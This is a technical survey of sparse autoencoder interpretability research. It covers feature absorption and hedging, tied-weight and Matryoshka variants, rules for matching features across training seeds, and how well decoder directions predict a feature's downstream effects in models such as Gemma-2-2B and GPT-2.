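### Absorption in trained toy models

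The proof compares SAEs within one family and does not show that training produces a member of that family. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four features on four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, both the encoder and the decoder recovered all four. When one of the rare concepts occurred only alongside the common one, the SAE showed absorption between those two, and the other two features were unaffected.

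Letting the common concept's strength vary produced partial absorption. With both concepts at strength 1, the specific feature was active at 1.27 and the general feature at only 0.22. When the common concept's strength fell to 0.75, the general feature switched off. The specific feature's decoder is fixed, so it always adds the two concepts in the same proportion, and the general feature adds whatever part of the common concept is still missing.

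Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy isn't strict. When the rare concept occurred with the common one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the general feature's activation was 1 when only the common concept was present and 0.67 when both were. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. Its number of active features is fixed, so using one feature in place of two frees a place for another.

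### "Short" and "starts with S" in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a word, a concept with known right answers. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation vector whether the word starts with that letter. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for the feature whose encoder direction best matched the probe.

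In one SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 features and 59 active per token, feature 6510 appeared to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But it did not activate on the token "short", where feature 1085, which activates on variants of that word, did.

Feature 1085's decoder had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 usually is, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction.

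Chanin and colleagues then ablated features on "short" and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, and ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the part of feature 1085's decoder that lay along the probe and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So this decoder contained another concept's direction, and Gemma used that part of it to name the letter.

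A cosine of 0.12 is still small. If the decoder direction had the same cosine with the concept's true direction, the absorbed part would make up 1.4% of the decoder's squared length, and removing it would leave a vector with a cosine of 0.99 with the original. Someone matching features by cosine similarity would hardly notice the difference. But a word's feature could also absorb many other general properties of the word, such as its part of speech or its length. Removing ten perpendicular components of the same size would lower the cosine to 0.93.

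A probe's weights are a filter in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, so they may not point along the true direction of "starts with S". The value of 0.12 means that the feature raises the probe's score, but it is only a rough measure of how much of the true direction the feature's decoder contains, so the ablations are stronger evidence.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's main features was active, and one other feature had an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than any other feature's. That feature's cosine with the probe also had to exceed 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of the letter's tokens that the probe got right.

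The cosine requirement rules out very little, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. Its purpose was to avoid running compute-intensive ablations on features that were obviously unrelated to the letter.

Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including those they trained on two other small models, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Absorption was more frequent with wider dictionaries and with sparser activations. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35.

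Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. But Shi and colleagues point out that nobody reported how often the measure finds absorption where there is none. All the rates come from first-letter spelling, where every word belongs to exactly one of 26 general concepts, so rates for other kinds of concept could be quite different.

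### Why an optimal dictionary absorbs

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a reason to doubt that a better encoder would solve the problem. He studies which dictionaries can be optimal in sparse coding, which has no encoder.

His condition for a pair of features is easy to state. Let $m_j$ be the average activation of feature $j$, and take only the inputs on which feature $i$ is off. Then $-\cos(d_i, d_j)$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

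$$\frac{z_j}{m_j} - 1$$

on those inputs. Suppose feature $i$ stands for "dog" and feature $j$ for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the expression is always $-1$ and the cosine has to be 1. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot keep a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature with different directions if the first is active on every labrador.

A small change to such a dictionary shows why. Lower the activation of "dog" by $\varepsilon z_j$, and add $\varepsilon d_i$ to the decoder of "labrador". The reconstruction stays exactly the same:

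$$(z_i - \varepsilon z_j)\, d_i + z_j\,(d_j + \varepsilon d_i) = z_i d_i + z_j d_j .$$

The sum of activations falls by $\varepsilon z_j$. Rescaling the new decoder to length 1 adds back about $\varepsilon z_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$, so the change lowers the sum overall unless the two directions are identical. This argument holds for true directions at any angle to each other, whereas the proof by Chanin and colleagues assumed they were perpendicular.

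The dictionary can become stable by absorption, so that the "dog" feature means "dog, but not a labrador". It can also split "dog" into a separate feature for each breed, and then every breed's decoder must include the "dog" direction. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has a "dog" feature but no "labrador" feature, the "dog" decoder must include some of the labrador direction, even when the two directions are perpendicular. So with this objective, a strict hierarchy leaves at least one decoder with a mixture of directions.

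Dorrell tested the condition on a standard SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 features, or about 14 million pairs, none violated it on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a feature for French loan words was active every time a feature for words like "as" was. These results fit the theory, but the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. The theory also covers only the ideal dictionary problem, not any particular encoder.

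The language model itself may also merge concepts that usually occur together. Shi and colleagues note that a merged feature could then describe the model correctly even if it doesn't match a person's list of concepts. Calling a decoder contaminated assumes that the model keeps the concepts separate. This assumption seems reasonable for "short", since Gemma can name the first letter of almost any word, but for many other pairs nobody has checked it.

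### Hedging mixes concepts into both vectors

In feature hedging, an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts into one feature. The table compares hedging with absorption, following Chanin and colleagues.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts involved | One occurs only, or mostly, with the other | Any correlated pair |
| Features available | One for each concept | One for the pair |
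| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| General feature | Clean decoder, distorted encoder | Mixture in both |
| Specific feature | Distorted decoder, clean encoder | None |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

Absorption can leave one of a feature's two directions correct, but hedging mixes other features into both the encoder and the decoder. Because the two then contain roughly the same mixture, their cosine similarity can be close to 1 even when the decoder direction contains other features.

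The sparsity penalty prevents some kinds of hedging but not others. In toy models with two concepts and one feature, Chanin and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty removed the mixture when the correlation was positive but fairly weak. A feature that includes part of the second concept is active more often, which increases the penalty. The penalty does not prevent hedging when the mixture leaves the feature active no more often. This happens in a strict hierarchy, where the specific concept never occurs without the general one, and with a negative correlation, where the feature includes some of the opposite of the second concept's direction.

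They also examined hedging in an SAE with tied weights and a single feature. In one case, the general concept $p$ occurred alone in 30% of inputs and with the specific concept $c$ in 10%. Without a sparsity penalty or bias, the best direction is proportional to $p + 0.30\,c$, which has a cosine of 0.96 with $p$. With the two frequencies swapped, it is proportional to $p + 0.85\,c$, which has a cosine of 0.76. Adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum in either case, so tying the weights does not reduce hedging.

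### The case for tied weights

Besides the reasons Cunningham and colleagues gave for tying their weights, supporters say that tying makes an SAE simpler to explain. For each feature, a tied SAE measures how much of a direction is in the input and adds the same direction back, whereas an untied SAE detects one direction and adds another.

Another argument for tying the weights is that it makes ablation convenient. Suppose a feature with tied weights of length 1 is active at 5. Subtracting $5d$ from the activation vector lowers the feature's score by exactly 5, to zero, and changes another feature's score only if that feature's encoder direction overlaps with $d$. But the exact drop to zero requires only $w \cdot d = 1$, which also holds for a dual direction.

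Absorption causes a more serious problem for ablation. In the two-dimensional example, ablating the specific feature on the input $p + c$ subtracts $(1, 1)$ and leaves zero, so it removes the general concept too. An experimenter would attribute the whole effect to the specific concept, because the general feature was off.

Tying the weights rules out that solution, which requires the general feature to be active on $p$ and off on $p + c$. If the feature's encoder has to equal its decoder, $(1, 0)$, its score is 1 on both inputs, and a bias shifts both scores equally. To be active only on $p$, the feature needs an encoder with a negative component along $c$, but with tied weights that component would also appear in the decoder and distort the reconstruction of $p$.

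Some of the researchers who discovered absorption later tried tied weights in toy models. In the setup with four perpendicular concepts, the tied SAE recovered all four true directions, including the pair that an untied SAE had absorbed.

They then added superposition by placing ten concepts in nine dimensions, with a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value between any two directions. The general concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other nine in 5% each, and one of the nine occurred only with the general concept. The untied SAE again showed absorption. The tied SAE recovered all ten directions, but its reconstruction was no longer perfect.

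That result is encouraging, but tying has very little downside in this setting. On average only 0.7 concepts are present at a time, so there is seldom any cross-talk to cancel. With an overlap of only 0.1, the dual direction for a pair of features is almost the same as the decoder direction, so an untied encoder could improve little on it. The experiments did not include a language model or test whether tying prevents features that combine independent concepts, such as a "red triangle" feature in place of separate "red" and "triangle" features.

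### What tying costs

The drawback of tying the weights is that an SAE can no longer cancel cross-talk by turning an encoder direction away from its decoder direction. Costa and Tolooshams showed that tied weights push the decoder directions of features that are active together towards being perpendicular. If the language model's own directions for two such concepts have a cosine of 0.6, a perpendicular pair can match one of them exactly and the other with a cosine of 0.8, or both with a cosine of 0.95. Tying then distorts the decoder directions, which is the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

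An untied encoder can help or harm because it can score a feature as "amount of A minus amount of B". The subtraction removes a false signal when A and B are different concepts with overlapping directions, but it removes a true signal when every B is also an A. Training lowers the loss in both cases, and the loss has no term that distinguishes them.

Opponents of tying add that untied SAEs need fewer active features on real data, and that most of their features are still interpretable. Supporters reply that some of this sparsity may come from absorption, which would make it undesirable. They also point out that a model may represent some very common properties, such as whether a word is a noun, and that an accurate SAE would then need more active features.

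Tests on language models show the drawback of tying the weights more clearly than the benefit. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports results for SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Tying reduced the number of features that were never active but made reconstruction worse. Aligned training, which uses a weaker constraint, improved both.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses another compromise, starting training with tied weights and then penalising large weights. If the decoders have a fixed length of 1, an L2 penalty affects only the encoder. The shortest encoder whose dot product with a decoder is 1 is the decoder itself, so the penalty should favour agreement between the two without requiring it.

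The loss of accuracy is largely avoidable. In Costa and Tolooshams's comparison, a tied encoder with a bias and a free length did nearly as well as a separate encoder. Neither change would allow absorption in the two-dimensional example, because the general feature would still have the same score on $p$ and $p + c$. Measuring absorption in tied SAEs with these changes would help test whether the toy results carry over.

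### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs leave the encoder free and change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of the nested dictionaries. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 ,$$

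where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes.

If the inner dictionary in the two-dimensional example contains only the general feature, the clean solution's inner reconstruction of $p + c$ is $p$, with a squared error of 1. In the absorbed solution, the general feature is off, so the inner reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. With an L1 penalty at both levels, absorption reduces the penalty by $0.59\lambda$ on the full dictionary and by $\lambda$ on the inner one. The absorbed solution therefore has a lower total loss than the clean one only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63.

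Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, using five nested sizes starting at 2,048. The comparison below is with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs that also average 40 active features per token.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their features' decoder directions had lower cosines with their nearest neighbours, as we would expect if specific features no longer contain the directions of general ones. In the benchmark results that Shi and colleagues review, widening the dictionary made absorption worse for every kind of SAE except Matryoshka. They caution that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the trained SAE is not evidence that the language model uses it.

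The inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are small. In the example, the inner dictionary is a one-feature SAE. If $c$ accompanies a quarter of the occurrences of $p$, minimizing the inner reconstruction error alone would give the general feature the decoder direction $p + 0.30\,c$. Absorption left that feature with a clean decoder, so nesting can improve the specific feature's decoder while making the general feature's worse.

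Chanin and colleagues tried to make absorption and hedging cancel, since absorption puts a negative amount of the specific concept into the general feature's encoder and hedging puts in a positive amount. In a toy model with three equally common specific concepts, they got nearly perfect features by giving the inner reconstruction a weight of 0.25. When the three concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them, and the best compromise left slight hedging on the most common and slight absorption on the rarest.

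On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each of five levels a fixed fraction of the next larger level's weight. With a fraction of about 0.75, the SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, including one for how well features separate concepts, and absorption stayed low. They expect that removing both problems would take a separate weight for each feature.

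## Which direction shows that two autoencoders found the same feature

The features of an SAE have no fixed order. Swapping features 3 and 7, along with their vectors and biases, does not change what the SAE computes. Feature 3 of one SAE therefore need not correspond to feature 3 of another, and researchers have to work out which features match. They usually do this by comparing decoder directions. This works well as a quick screen, but experiments that check the matches show that features with similar decoder directions can still differ in when they are active.

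### Two ways of pairing features

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour matching. For each feature $i$ of SAE A, it takes the highest decoder cosine with any feature of SAE B:

$$s_i = \max_j \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B).$$

Feature $i$ counts as found again if $s_i$ exceeds a cutoff, usually 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this rule.

The number of matches depends on which SAE the comparison starts from. Suppose SAEs A and B have four features each, and all four of A's point close to a single feature of B, while B's other three point elsewhere. Then every feature in A has a match in B, but only one feature in B has a match in A. Something similar happens when a larger SAE splits a concept into several features. Bussmann and Leask found a weekday feature in an SAE with 768 features, while an SAE with 49,152 had features for single days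 instead.

One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, so it may not pair a feature with its nearest neighbour. For example, suppose $A_1$ has a cosine of 0.94 with $B_1$ and 0.87 with $B_2$, while $A_2$ has a cosine of 0.87 with $B_1$ and 0.17 with $B_2$. Both of A's features are nearest to $B_1$. The algorithm pairs $A_1$ with $B_2$ and $A_2$ with $B_1$, because this pairing totals 1.74 and the other totals 1.11. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also tries a stricter rule, which discards a pair if either feature has another partner above the cutoff.

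For SAEs of equal size, the choice between the first two methods seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) matched features both ways in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and 97.8% of the features matched by either method were matched by both.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* ignores the sign of the cosine. SAE activations are never negative, so two features with opposite decoders push the reconstruction in opposite directions, and there seems to be little reason to count them as the same feature.

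### Adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one

Bussmann and Leask tested whether decoder similarity indicates which features of a larger SAE are missing from a smaller one. They trained SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and found the nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE for every feature of the larger one. A feature active on "with" had a neighbour with a similarity of 0.99, while the closest match for a feature active on "make sure" was a feature for words like "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of 0.35.

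They then added each of the 1,536 features to the smaller SAE, one at a time, and measured the change in its reconstruction error.

| Highest decoder cosine with the smaller SAE | Features | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 or below | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 features in the first row at once lowered the error by almost 10%. Features in the second row mostly raised the error because the smaller SAE already represented their information, so adding them made the reconstruction overshoot.

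A short calculation shows why the change comes near 0.7. Let $r$ be the smaller SAE's error on some input, and let the new feature have activation $z$ and a decoder $d$ of length 1. Adding it changes the squared error by

$$\lVert r - z d \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot r),$$

so the feature helps only if the smaller SAE has missed more than half of its contribution. Suppose the input is simply $zd$ and the smaller SAE represents it with one feature, whose decoder has a cosine of $c$ with $d$ and whose activation is the best possible, $cz$. Then $d \cdot r = z(1 - c^2)$, and the new feature helps when $c^2 < 1/2$, or $c$ below about 0.71.

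Bussmann and Leask call their cutoff of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because most features switch from lowering the error to raising it at around that value, so the table is not an independent test of the cutoff. In the table, 96% of the features below the cutoff lowered the error, so a low decoder cosine is a good sign that a feature is new. A high cosine is weaker evidence of duplication, since 32% of the features above the cutoff also lowered the error. Some of these may have had a neighbour that had a similar decoder direction but was inactive on the relevant inputs.

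Bussmann and Leask also found that decoder cosine similarity correlated highly with the activation comparison that Bricken and colleagues had used, so they chose cosine similarity, which takes less compute. But they reported the correlation only for similar features, so it is little evidence about the rest.

### When the encoder stays fixed and the decoder moves

Bussmann and Leask also built combined SAEs. They started with the smallest dictionary, worked through the larger ones, and added every feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with those of all the features already included. The added features still overlapped somewhat, so adding too many made the reconstruction overshoot along shared directions. To correct this, they retrained the decoders on 100 million tokens and kept the encoders fixed.

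Most of the retrained decoder directions stayed close to the originals. Two moved further, to cosines of 0.73 and 0.74 with their originals (angles of about 43 degrees), but each feature still promoted largely the same tokens as before. These two features only just pass the 0.7 threshold for matching the features they were copied from.

In this case, we can match each feature to its original by its encoder. The encoder vectors and biases did not change, so every feature was active on exactly the same inputs as before. Someone who identified features by decoder direction alone would have to conclude that adding new features to the dictionary had nearly turned one existing feature into another.

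The encoders were fixed in this experiment, so the decoders had to adjust for other features. The usual argument for the decoder, that only the encoder has to make this adjustment, therefore does not apply here. For example, take two SAEs in a plane with one feature each. The first has $(1, 0)$ as both its encoder and decoder vectors, and the second has $(0.6, 0.8)$ as both. If we combine them and keep the encoders, the decoders must become $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ to reconstruct the input exactly when both features are active. These decoders are the dual directions from the earlier two-feature example, where they were encoders, and each has a cosine of 0.8 with the decoder it replaced.

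The experiment doesn't show that the encoder vector is a better identifier in general. Ordinary training changes both vectors, and keeping one fixed guarantees that it will look like the better identifier. The evidence that the features' effects survived is also limited to two examples and their top tokens, which leave out much of what a vector does.

### Rare features with a common encoder direction

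Encoder similarity can fail much more badly. The clearest case is the rare features that Nanda left out of his median cosine, which made up about 60% of that SAE's dictionary. Of these, 97.5% had encoder directions with a cosine above 0.95 to their common mean, but no single direction accounted for much of the variation in their decoders. On one input, 95% of the rare features were active together.

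Nanda then trained a second SAE from another seed. It also had a cluster of rare features, and the mean encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine of 0.96. If the features deviate from their means independently, a rare feature from one SAE and a rare feature from the other would typically have an encoder cosine of about 0.87 or more. Nearest-neighbour matching on encoders would therefore wrongly count most of the dictionary as found again, which matching on decoders would avoid. The rare features did not seem interpretable, and removing them hardly affected how well the SAE preserved the language model's performance.

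One reader of Nanda's results proposed that the rare features are useless ones that are becoming permanently inactive. This is plausible because, when such a feature is active, the sparsity penalty dominates the update to its encoder and pushes it away from the input. Many features pushed away from similar inputs could end up with similar encoders. The decoder updates follow the reconstruction error, which differs from one input to the next, so they don't push the decoders toward a common direction.

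Nanda found the general idea persuasive, but nobody tested it properly. The reader expected the features to become steadily rarer during training, but in Nanda's run, which reset rare features at intervals, they became more common after about 1.6 billion tokens. Nanda also trained a new SAE with its weights forced perpendicular to the shared direction, and another cluster formed around a different direction. This suggests that the shared direction is a by-product of training more than a particular concept in the model, although the data or the model must influence it because different seeds agree on it.

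### How many features return with a new seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose use both vectors to guard against the weaknesses of each. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders. They count a feature as shared only if both runs match it to the same feature and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

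The main pair of SAEs had 32,768 features each and read the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. By the strict rule, 42% of the features were shared, so the encoder and decoder runs must have agreed on a partner for at least that many. The average cosine was 0.72 where the runs agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. So in most disagreements neither vector had a close counterpart, and there is little sign of a large group of features with matching encoders and unrelated decoders, or the reverse.

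Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds and found that about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, so a missing match doesn't mean a feature is noise. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between two seeds. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the share, and longer training raised it.

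At the other extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with 15 features on a reasoning model, using five seeds. One-to-one matching at the same cutoff paired 93.3% of the features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and matched features using decoders alone. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. The language model, layer and dictionary size also differ from those behind the 42% figure, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of dropping the encoder.

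Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. With 64 active features per token, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and 10% in at most 5%. In an SAE with an L1 penalty and about as many active features, 81% of features were in the first group and almost none in the second, but this SAE reconstructed its input less well. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the first group nearly disappeared. Decoder matches across seeds therefore depend on structure that the language model has learned.

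Comparing single vectors may be the wrong way to match the unstable features. Their decoder directions differed between SAEs but lay in much the same lower-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs found the plane every time but divided it up differently, and the chance that one of those features reappeared was only about 0.25. Different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, so comparing individual axes does not show that two SAEs found the same one.

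SAEs can also look more alike than they should because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why other researchers could match Gemma Scope features so well between neighbouring layers.

### SAEs trained on the model's output

The decoder rule is more doubtful for end-to-end SAEs. Their loss mainly compares the language model's normal output with its output when it runs on the reconstruction, rather than rewarding an accurate copy of $x$. In the paper that introduced these SAEs, decoder directions differed a great deal between seeds.

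One reader suggested that the encoders might agree even when the decoders differ. If the rest of the model acted as a fixed matrix $J$, the loss would depend only on $J(x - \hat{x})$, so adding to $d_i$ any vector that $J$ maps to zero would not change the loss. For example, the decoders from two seeds might share a component that affects the output, and each might also have a component of the same length that has no effect. If the two ineffective components are perpendicular, the decoders have a cosine of 0.5 but identical effects. The decoders of an ordinary SAE can vary much less in this way because its loss penalises errors in every direction.

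The reader soon conceded that encoders might have a similar freedom, in which case activations were the right thing to compare. For each pair of features, the reader divided the number of inputs on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. After removing features with fewer than 10 activations, the reader found that features of end-to-end SAEs overlapped much less across seeds than those of ordinary SAEs, and concluded that end-to-end SAEs do learn different features with different seeds. The low decoder cosines had correctly suggested this, but they could not have established it without the activations.

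### Checking the matches

Suvorikova and colleagues applied several rules for matching features to the same five SAEs, each with 64 features and trained on the activations of a tiny language model for children's stories. Only 1% of features had a match in another SAE when the rule was decoder cosine with a cutoff of 0.7, compared with 29–31%, depending on the topic of the stories, when it was activation similarity with the same cutoff.

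A cutoff of 0.7 is easier to reach with activation similarity than with decoder similarity. These SAEs have 16 of 64 features active on every token, so a typical feature is active on a quarter of tokens. Two unrelated features that are always equally strong when active would therefore have an activation similarity of 0.25, while the similarity between unrelated decoder directions averages about zero. The SAEs are also unusual in having no more features than the model has dimensions.

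The choice of how to match features may not matter for ranking training methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched features of the image model CLIP once by their decoder directions and once by their activations on 50,000 images, and the methods ranked in the same order both times. Deciding whether two particular features are the same is harder.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested individual pairs by their effects. The experiment used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five seeds in each of three settings. Li paired features one-to-one by decoder cosine, ablated a feature and its partner separately, and compared the changes in the model's output over 500 images. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, a pair passes when

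$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25 .$$

Each setting had 2,560 pairs.

| Setting | Active features per token | All pairs that pass | Pairs that pass when both cosines exceed 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 70% | 89% |

Only pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 passed in these settings. This supports Paulo and Belrose's decision to require both, but the condition also let through many pairs with different effects.

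Li also made copies of each SAE that kept the decoders in place and shuffled the encoders and biases among the features. Every feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed. No cutoff on decoder cosine alone could have excluded these pairs. Real SAEs are not shuffled like this, so the table is a better guide to how often the information missing from the decoder matters.

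Li used a separate setting to fit a rule that predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. The rule was wrong for 2–3% of pairs, mostly by rejecting pairs that passed. The much lower cutoff for encoders would make sense if some of the difference between encoder vectors has no effect on activations.

Comparing what the features add to the activation vector did better still, with errors on about 1% of pairs. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $q$ the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. With decoders of length 1, the same error measure, taken at the SAE's own layer, is

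$$1 + q^2 - 2q\,c\,\rho .$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so the error can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach an error that low even if their activations are identical. The usual cutoff may be reasonable for deciding whether a dictionary already covers a direction, but it is much too low for deciding whether one feature can replace another.

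Li added this rule after seeing the first results, but it still outperformed the rule with two cosines on new images and on a second sample of features. Ignoring the decoder direction by setting $c$ to 1 reduced errors on the new images from 42 to 33 in the first setting but raised them from 27 to 54 in the second.

Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. Among pairs where either cosine was 0.7 or lower, this replacement passed at most 11 times in any setting. If the shared spaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 also exist in these image models, they are not enough to reproduce a feature. The second SAE's decoders may span the missing direction, but its activations would also have to add up to the right amount on each input.

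## How well the decoder direction predicts a feature's downstream effect

The usual argument for identifying a feature by its decoder direction $d_i$ is that $d_i$ defines the feature's downstream effect. This combines two claims. One is that the feature acts on the rest of the model only through $d_i$, which is true by construction. The other is that knowing $d_i$ is enough to predict the effect of intervening on the feature, which is an empirical claim. How well it holds depends on the layer, the context and the strength of the intervention.

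### What the effect depends on

Let $F(x)$ be the logits that the model produces when the activation vector at the SAE's layer is $x$ and the rest of the prompt stays the same. For a feature with a small contribution, the earlier first-order formula for the effect of ablation on one output extends to all the logits:

$$\Delta_i(x) \approx -z_i\, J(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $x$. This matrix belongs to the language model and, unlike $d_i$, it changes with the text.

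Suppose an output is the product $x_1 x_2$, so that one part of the activation vector controls how the model uses another part. A feature has decoder direction $d = (1, 0)$ and activation 1. Ablating it lowers $x_1$ by 1, which changes the output by $-x_2$. The output falls by 2 if $x_2 = 2$, rises by 2 if $x_2 = -2$ and stays the same if $x_2 = 0$. The decoder direction is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict which change will occur.

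For SAEs on the residual stream, $J$ has a useful structure. Each later layer adds something to the stream without erasing what is already there, so $d_i$ itself reaches the end of the model, along with whatever the later layers compute from it. Leaving out the final normalisation,

$$J(x) = W_U\,(I + R(x)),$$

where $R(x)$ is the response of the later layers to a small change in $x$. The logit lens omits $R(x)$ and therefore gives the same reading, $W_U d_i$, in every context. That omission should matter least near the end of the model, where few layers remain.

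### Parts of the decoder that have no effect

Some directions may have no effect in any context, as in the MLP layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. The same is true of Nanda's SAE, which reads 2,048 neurons. A fixed matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps these neurons to 512 numbers, so at least 75% of the dimensions cannot affect the output. Among random directions, the share of squared length in those dimensions would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points. Nanda found that this share varied much more among real features, so we can't correct for it with one constant.

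Dimensions that have no downstream effect can give two features with identical effects a low decoder cosine, or two features with unrelated effects a high one. For example, suppose two decoder directions each have 75% of their squared length in these dimensions. If those parts are identical and the remaining parts are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.75. This is above the usual cutoff of 0.7, even though the two features may have unrelated effects.

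The cosine between $J d_i$ and $J d_j$, which appeared in the formula of Suvorikova and colleagues, avoids both errors because it weights each direction by how much it matters later:

$$\cos(J d_i, J d_j) = \frac{d_i^{\top} J^{\top} J\, d_j}{\sqrt{(d_i^{\top} J^{\top} J\, d_i)(d_j^{\top} J^{\top} J\, d_j)}} .$$

Here $J^{\top} J$ has the same role that the activations' covariance matrix had in comparing encoders. In Nanda's model, using $W_{\text{out}}$ in place of $J$ is enough to remove the ineffective dimensions. Nanda recommended the simpler solution of training the SAE on the layer's output after $W_{\text{out}}$.

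### Ablating features with readable decoders

The best evidence that decoder directions predict effects comes from ablations by Liu and Deng. At each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight layers in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B, they drew 100 features whose top logit lens tokens formed a coherent group. For each feature, they ran the model on the prompt that activates the feature most, cutting the prompt off at the token where the feature peaks. They then ablated the feature and measured the change in the logit of its top logit lens token.

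As a control, they ablated a second feature active at the same position, with no coherent group of tokens and a decoder vector of nearly the same length. Ablating the feature changed the logit more than ablating its control did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. A change of 0.8 alters a token's odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of about 1,200.

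The effects were largest near the end of both models. In Llama, the median rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30. We would expect this if the layers that the logit lens skips are its main source of error, although larger activations in later layers could produce the same trend.

The controls make the gap look larger than it should. In the first-order formula, the effect of an ablation scales with both $z_i$ and the length of $d_i$, but Liu and Deng matched only the length. Each tested feature was at its peak activation on a prompt chosen for it, while its control only had to be active on that prompt. Every decoder vector in Gemma Scope has a length of 1, so matching lengths changed nothing for half of the layers. Some of the difference may therefore come from activation strength rather than direction. A control with the same value of $z_i$ would show whether it does.

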